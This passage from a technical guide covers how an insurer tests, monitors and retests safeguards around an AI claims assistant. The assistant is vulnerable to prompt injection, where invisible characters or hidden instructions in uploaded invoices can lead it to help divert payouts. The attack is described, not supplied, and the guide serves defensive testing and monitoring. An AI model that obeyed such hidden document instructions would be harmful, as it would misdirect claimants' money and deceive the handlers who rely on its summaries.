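The insurer is still unsure about the classifier, so it runs the classifier for four weeks without blocking anything. The classifier scores every live document and records which ones it would have blocked. Handlers read all of those and a random sample of the rest. This gives the insurer a false-block rate on its own traffic without delaying any customer's claim.

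The flaw stays open during such a trial unless something else covers it, so the insurer keeps its other safeguards on. It also needs to store enough of each document to investigate a block, which reduces privacy. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this hurts its relations with customers.

A trial without blocking can't show how customers react to a block. They might upload the document again, phone the insurer or give up. The insurer next turns on blocking for 5% of customers and compares their completed claims and complaints with everyone else's. It keeps each customer and repair shop in one group, because a shop could otherwise resend a blocked document until it reached a route without blocking.

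After the release, the insurer checks that its wrappers are active on every production route, including old versions of the app and the backup system. Documents may arrive through the website, the mobile app, email, a call-centre tool or an overnight job, and each route may run on servers in several regions. An automated test uses a test claim to repeat the filter's marker check on each route every hour.

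The test can cover only listed routes. To find unlisted routes, the insurer compares the number of model calls on its provider's bill with the number in the filter's log. If the provider charged for 20,412 calls in a day and the filter logged 19,870, engineers have to explain the other 542. Some may be automatic retries, but others may come from a forgotten route.

### Recording the decision

Someone who reads the decision six months later needs to know what the insurer approved and why. The US government's letter lifting the controls on Anthropic's models set out conditions of this kind. According to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, it allowed the government to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The insurer's record has similar conditions and an end date:

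| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A person who can only supply documents and messages cannot redirect a payout using the kinds of attack listed in the regression suite |
| Evidence | 60 held-out cases run five times each with no failures; every sequence of up to four permitted function calls; 160 hours of red-teaming on the earlier version and 24 on this one |
| Remaining failure rate | Up to 1.8% for variants like the held-out cases; not established for a skilled attacker against the confirmation step |
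| False blocks | 1.5% of sampled real documents, mostly genuine changes of bank that wait for a handler |
| Product version | The pinned model and the versions of every wrapper |
| Owner | The head of claims, who can switch off the assistant's access to claim records |
| Expiry date | 31 January 2027, or earlier if the model or a wrapper changes |

Someone accountable for any resulting losses and complaints should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the business. The engineer who built the filter may be a poor judge of this.

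The payment-card industry has used a similar record for years. Under its data security standard, a company that has a legitimate technical or business reason why it can't meet a requirement may use a compensating control, a different measure that achieves the same purpose. The company fills in a worksheet with the reason, the purpose of the original requirement, the added risk, the substitute, and how the substitute was tested and will be maintained. The insurer's reason would be that it can't change the model's weights.

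Card companies can't make up for a missed requirement with a measure that the standard already requires. The insurer should apply the same rule and not present its usual payout checks as a new defence. An assessor also reviews each compensating control every year. The worksheet has no separate field for a remaining failure rate, so the insurer would have to add one.

Software suppliers use the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format to tell customers whether a known vulnerability affects a product. A supplier can declare its product "not affected" on the grounds that inline mitigations already exist. Under guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, the protection must be built in, attackers must not be able to get around it, users must not be able to turn it off, and it must completely prevent exploitation by known methods.

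A filter that stops 99% of attacks doesn't meet that standard. The insurer's restriction might meet it for the narrow claim that the assistant can't write to the payout field, but a misleading summary can still lead a handler to write to it. If the insurer published a VEX statement about the payout fraud, it should therefore give the status as "affected" and describe its wrappers in the recommended-action field.

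## Retesting when the model underneath changes

The insurer's approval of its wrappers expires if the model changes. Some changes come with a new version number and date, but others happen under the same name. The insurer therefore needs a way to detect changes as well as a plan for retesting.

### What can change

A new version is the easiest change to handle, because the insurer can test it before switching. If the insurer calls the model by an alias, however, the provider decides when to switch. Pinning a version should prevent that, as long as the provider keeps serving that version. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected the switch from the answers (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026),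 and the company's public changelog confirmed it. Even customers who used the full name, including the version number, would have received the new model.

Providers also retire models. They usually announce a date, which gives the insurer a deadline for testing a replacement. Sometimes there is no time to test one, as when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order. The insurer should therefore keep in reserve a second model that has already passed its tests.

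Some requests may go to a different model or host from the rest. Fable 5.1 passes certain blocked requests to an older model. Gateways such as OpenRouter, which forward requests to many hosting companies, can fall back on another host. *KBF* (2026), a method for recognising a model by its answers, fixes the host and turns off this fallback before taking reference measurements. The insurer should do the same in its tests, then check whether the live product can still use the fallback.

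The same model can behave differently on another company's servers. Some hosts save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where software reaches a hosted model) offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave measurably different answers from Meta's published weights. Some differed from Meta's version more than a different model would have.

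Providers also add filters, as OpenAI did against repeated words, and edit their own products' system prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

The software that runs a model can fail too. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault inserted characters outside the basic English set into answers. Customers saw no change in the interface, and the bugs went undetected for weeks.

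### What new versions do to old cases

In an early and widely cited comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti and colleagues present this as a change without a new version, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that the two versions were openly different, so the result is evidence about upgrades, not silent changes. The measure was also strict, since a model that started adding a sentence of explanation to its code would score worse even if the code were just as good.

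Chishti and colleagues ran their own 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Tasks involving databases and logins stayed stable across models, while tasks requiring a strict data format often broke. An average over all the prompts would have hidden this difference, so they recommend a separate threshold for each kind of risk. The insurer can do this by reporting its results separately for each encoding and entry route.

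The researchers also found a database function that passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one test the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. With only three to five runs per prompt, chance is just as plausible. They used Claude's website, which doesn't show the exact model version or give control over the settings.

Larger studies confirm that a model can improve on average and still fail cases that its predecessor handled. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such a case a negative flip. They compared successive versions of small open models on questions with known answers. The upgrade from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 gave these results on four of their tests:

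| Test | Change in accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | +7.5 points | 180 of 3,437 (5.2%) |
| Short programs (MBPP) | +2.8 points | 40 of 296 (13.5%) |

The 29.3% probably overstates the problem. The models had to choose an answer without writing out their working, and the old model had been unsure about most of the lost answers. None of the tests involved attacks, and the largest model had nine billion parameters, so the percentages don't apply to the insurer's model. But a higher benchmark score is no evidence that a new version still passes a particular set of cases.

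Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three examples they report. It would also leave a tenth of the insurer's traffic exposed to the old model's flaw.

A new version can disrupt a model judge or a model-based filter in the same way. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same sets of instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query. With one set, exact agreement with human graders fell from 56% for GPT-4o Mini to 36% for GPT-5 Mini on one collection, and from 60% to 39% on another. With a second set, which had the model work through a list of questions about each passage, the same upgrade raised agreement on both collections.

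Yu and colleagues report that, with the first instructions, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the grades its predecessor got right. Their agreement figures are consistent with this number only if it is a share of all grades, which would mean that the newer model got wrong almost half of the grades its predecessor got right. For a smaller update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the rate was only 2.3%.

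The insurer should therefore avoid changing its judge and the assistant's model at once, or it won't know which change caused a different result. If the provider retires the judge's model, the insurer can run the old and new judges on the same stored summaries. A person then labels the summaries where their verdicts differ, along with a sample of the rest.

### Noticing a change

The insurer first logs the model identifier that the provider returns with each response, along with the date and a hash of the system prompt, a short code that changes if anyone edits the prompt. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a similar record for financial firms, plus a program that regularly checks the provider's current model version and automatically updates the agent's validation status if the version has changed. The insurer could connect such a program to the switch that controls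 the assistant's access to claim records.

Logs like these would have shown nothing unusual during Anthropic's serving faults. To find such changes, the insurer has to compare the model's answers over time.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues did this every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints from ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes, roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of what had really changed. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, two companies declined to give details and two didn't reply.

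A pinned model rented directly from its developer may therefore be more stable than an open model on a rented server. But the researchers sent only the letter "x" as a prompt, so they could have missed a new filter that reacts only to suspicious text. The insurer's nightly regression suite is more likely to reveal such a filter.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

Gao and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends 25 prompts to a reference model and to the endpoint, about ten times each, and keeps up to 50 tokens of every answer. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where both have the same token. The average count is A for pairs within the reference sample, B for pairs within the new sample, and C for pairs with one answer from each. These give a distance between the two samples:

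distance = A + B − 2C

If both samples come from the same model, an answer matches those in the other sample about as well as those in its own, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose A is 12, B is 13 and C is 9, which gives a distance of 7. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester mixes the two samples, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, then repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance of 7 or more, the tester reports a difference.

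A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% for quantized models and for models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the output. Power was much lower for the mildest loss of precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Replacing the model entirely was easier to detect, with a power of 100% for most pairs of models and about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

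The insurer has no copy of the model's weights, but it can use the endpoint's earlier answers as the reference for comparison. It can also use ordinary invoices as prompts, so the test covers the kind of text the assistant handles. In 2024, each comparison cost less than a dollar.

Later methods are cheaper and detect smaller changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used log probabilities, which measure how likely each possible token was. These contain more information than the chosen token alone, so one letter of input and one token of output are enough. The researchers tested the method on small models they had altered slightly, for example with a single step of extra training. It scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $146.

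Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter.

The 2026 method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detects model changes using only the text of the answers. At temperature zero, most short prompts always get the same first token. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and the answer varies between runs. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so one of the two answers disappears. The tester finds five such prompts, records 50 answers to each, and then collects three new answers per prompt every day.

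This method scored 0.90 in tests on altered models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, it found eight lasting changes, including the one at Together AI. The researchers found suitable prompts on only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, so the method doesn't work everywhere.

Some tests need a copy of the model's weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one for open models that detected a quantized substitute more often than earlier methods did. It also warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Ordinary invoices would be harder to recognise as tests.

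*API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose different temperatures, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting them, so a difference doesn't prove that the provider has replaced the model. The model may also have changed despite a pass. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies Gao and colleagues' test to companies that resell access to well-known models, cautions that the test covers only the samples collected. The insurer's wrapper could fail after a change too small for any of these tests to detect, so the nightly suite has to continue even when those tests find nothing.

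### Limiting false alarms

At the usual 5% significance level, a daily test will give about 18 false alarms a year if the model never changes. Engineers who investigate 18 false alarms may ignore the next real change. If the insurer waits for two positive results in a row, it can expect about one false alarm a year, assuming daily results are independent. However, a test with 77% power would then detect a real change within two days only about 60% of the time.

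The daily results are not fully independent, because the insurer compares every new sample with the same reference sample. An unusual reference sample can cause false alarms day after day. A larger one, spread over busy and quiet hours, makes this less likely, and the insurer has to collect it only once.

The alarm threshold also has to suit the size of the daily sample. In a simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj, a threshold set by a common method wrongly flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier because it didn't match the live test's sample size. The error disappeared when they set the threshold by repeating the exact comparison the live test would make. The insurer can check its own threshold by collecting several samples on a day when it has no reason to suspect a change and counting the alarms.

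Both teams led by Chauvin used much stricter rules than the 5% level. The log-probability method reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. The later method required the answers to stay close to the reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. That was reasonable for a study of past changes, but an insurer can't leave payouts exposed for four days while it waits for confirmation.

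A strict rule can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. The four-day rule measures difference on a scale from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. If 16% of requests go wrong, as at the worst point of Anthropic's routing fault, the true difference can't exceed 0.16. *API-TAIL* also treats replacing a small share of answers as the hard case.

After a first alarm, the insurer can collect a new, larger sample on the same day. If that sample also shows a difference, the insurer reruns the full set of tests.

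### Which tests to run first

After the underlying model changes, the insurer keeps its wrappers, system prompt and judge unchanged and repeats the three-arm test: the bare model, then the application with the wrappers off, then the wrapped system.

The bare model should be tested with more than the original invoice. Suppose the new version obeys that invoice in only 2 of 50 runs, down from 41, but obeys a different invisible code in 19 of 50. The old version had always ignored that code, so the insurer had left it out of the suite and off the filter's list. The flaw would then look almost gone in its reported form, but another form would get past the filter. The insurer kept the variants that didn't work on the old model so it could catch changes like this.

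The results lead to these decisions:

| Bare model | Wrapped system | Likely meaning | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw present | No failures | The wrappers still work | Adopts the new version if the benign documents also pass |
| Flaw present | Failures | The wrappers don't stop the flaw in this model | Stays on the old version, or switches off access to claim records if it can't |
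| Flaw not found | Failures | The application supplies something the bare test lacked, or the bare test missed a rare failure | Treats the flaw as present and repairs the wrappers |
| Flaw not found | No failures, few false blocks | The model may no longer have the flaw | Keeps the wrappers and collects more evidence |
| Flaw not found | No failures, but many false blocks | The wrapper may now do nothing except block legitimate documents | Checks whether it can remove the wrapper |

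If the flaw has disappeared from the model, tests of the whole product can't show whether the safeguards still work. The insurer can still test the filter and the restriction separately, because neither test calls the model. It can't test a system prompt instruction separately, because the instruction works only through the model.

The new version may also cause different false blocks. For example, if it writes longer summaries, it may mention payout accounts more often, and the rule that holds back summaries mentioning those accounts will block more harmless ones. The insurer therefore reruns its benign documents even when every attack fails.

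Retesting may also involve a regulator. Zhou notes that in regulated software, a large shift in a model's behaviour may require a new assessment or a notification, even if the company hasn't changed its own code.

### Comparing two versions case by case

The insurer stops the release if even one attack case changes an account. The old version already produced a few faulty summaries, though, so if the new version produces more in testing, the insurer has to decide whether the increase is real or due to chance.

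Suppose the suite has grown to 500 cases, and the insurer runs each one once on both versions, alternating between them. No account changes, but some summaries are wrong:

| | Correct on new version | Wrong on new version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on old version | 488 | 8 |
| Wrong on old version | 1 | 3 |

The old version fails 4 cases and the new one fails 11. If the insurer treated these as results from two unrelated sets of 500 cases, the p-value would be about 0.12, meaning that two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time. That would be weak evidence of a decline.

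Both versions faced the same cases, however, so the insurer can use a more sensitive comparison, the exact McNemar test. It ignores the 491 cases on which the versions agree. If the versions were equally good, each of the other nine would be as likely to fail on the old version as on the new one, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 1 to 8, in either direction, is:

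p = 2 × (1 + 9) / 2^9 = 0.039

In the brackets, 1 is the number of ways that none of the nine cases could fail only on the old version, and 9 is the number of ways that exactly one could. The result is below the usual limit of 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The margin is narrow, though, because p would have been 0.070 if one of the eight new failures had been a pass.

The test also assumes the cases are independent. If all eight new failures involve 40-page reports, they may have a single cause, and the insurer has learned that the new version handles long documents badly. If the insurer tests five categories separately at the 5% level, it has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

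A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. If five cases failed only on the new version and none failed only on the old one, p would be 0.063. The insurer should read every case that got worse, whatever the p-value, and rerun it perhaps 20 times on each version. A case that fails 15 times on the new version and never on the old one shows a real decline, even if the overall difference isn't statistically significant.

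### Removing the wrapper after an upstream fix

Suppose the upstream developer announces a version that no longer obeys invisible characters. The filter might now seem unnecessary, but the insurer should remove it only if several conditions hold:

- The upstream developer has explained what it changed. If it only added a filter of its own, that filter may be as narrow as OpenAI's first one against repeated words.
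- The product with the filter off meets the limit that the insurer set for the wrapped system, which again takes about 3,000 clean runs over hundreds of variants, including held-out ones.
- Red-teamers who know that the filter is off can't divert a payout, with at least as much time as they had before.
- Every model that can receive a document has the fix, including any fallback model and the one held in reserve.
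- The filter doesn't protect against anything else that the insurer cares about.

The last condition is a reason to keep some wrappers permanently. The restriction on payout details and the confirmation of new accounts also protect against visible instructions and forged letters, which the upstream fix doesn't address. The character filter adds less protection, but it affected only 6 of the 3,000 real documents, so there is little to gain from removing it. A classifier that delayed thousands of legitimate requests to stop this one flaw would be a much better candidate for removal.

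If the insurer decides to remove the filter, it can first set the filter to record hidden characters without deleting them, while keeping the other wrappers on. If a real document with a hidden instruction arrives during this period, the insurer can see whether the new model follows it. The trial needs an end date and someone to read the records.

The insurer also has to plan for going back to the old model, perhaps because the new one has a different fault. The old model still has the flaw, so the insurer has to restore the filter too. Storing the model version and the wrapper settings in one configuration file prevents an engineer from restoring one without the other. Going back can also introduce more errors than the upgrade did. In Yu and colleagues' tests, 6.7% of grades went from right to wrong in the upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and 21.8% did in the change from Llama 3.1 back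 to Llama 3.

The test for the flaw stays in the nightly suite after the filter is removed, and it runs on the model alone as well as on the product. A later model version could bring the flaw back, as newer Gemini models became better at reading invisible characters after Google accepted the first report.
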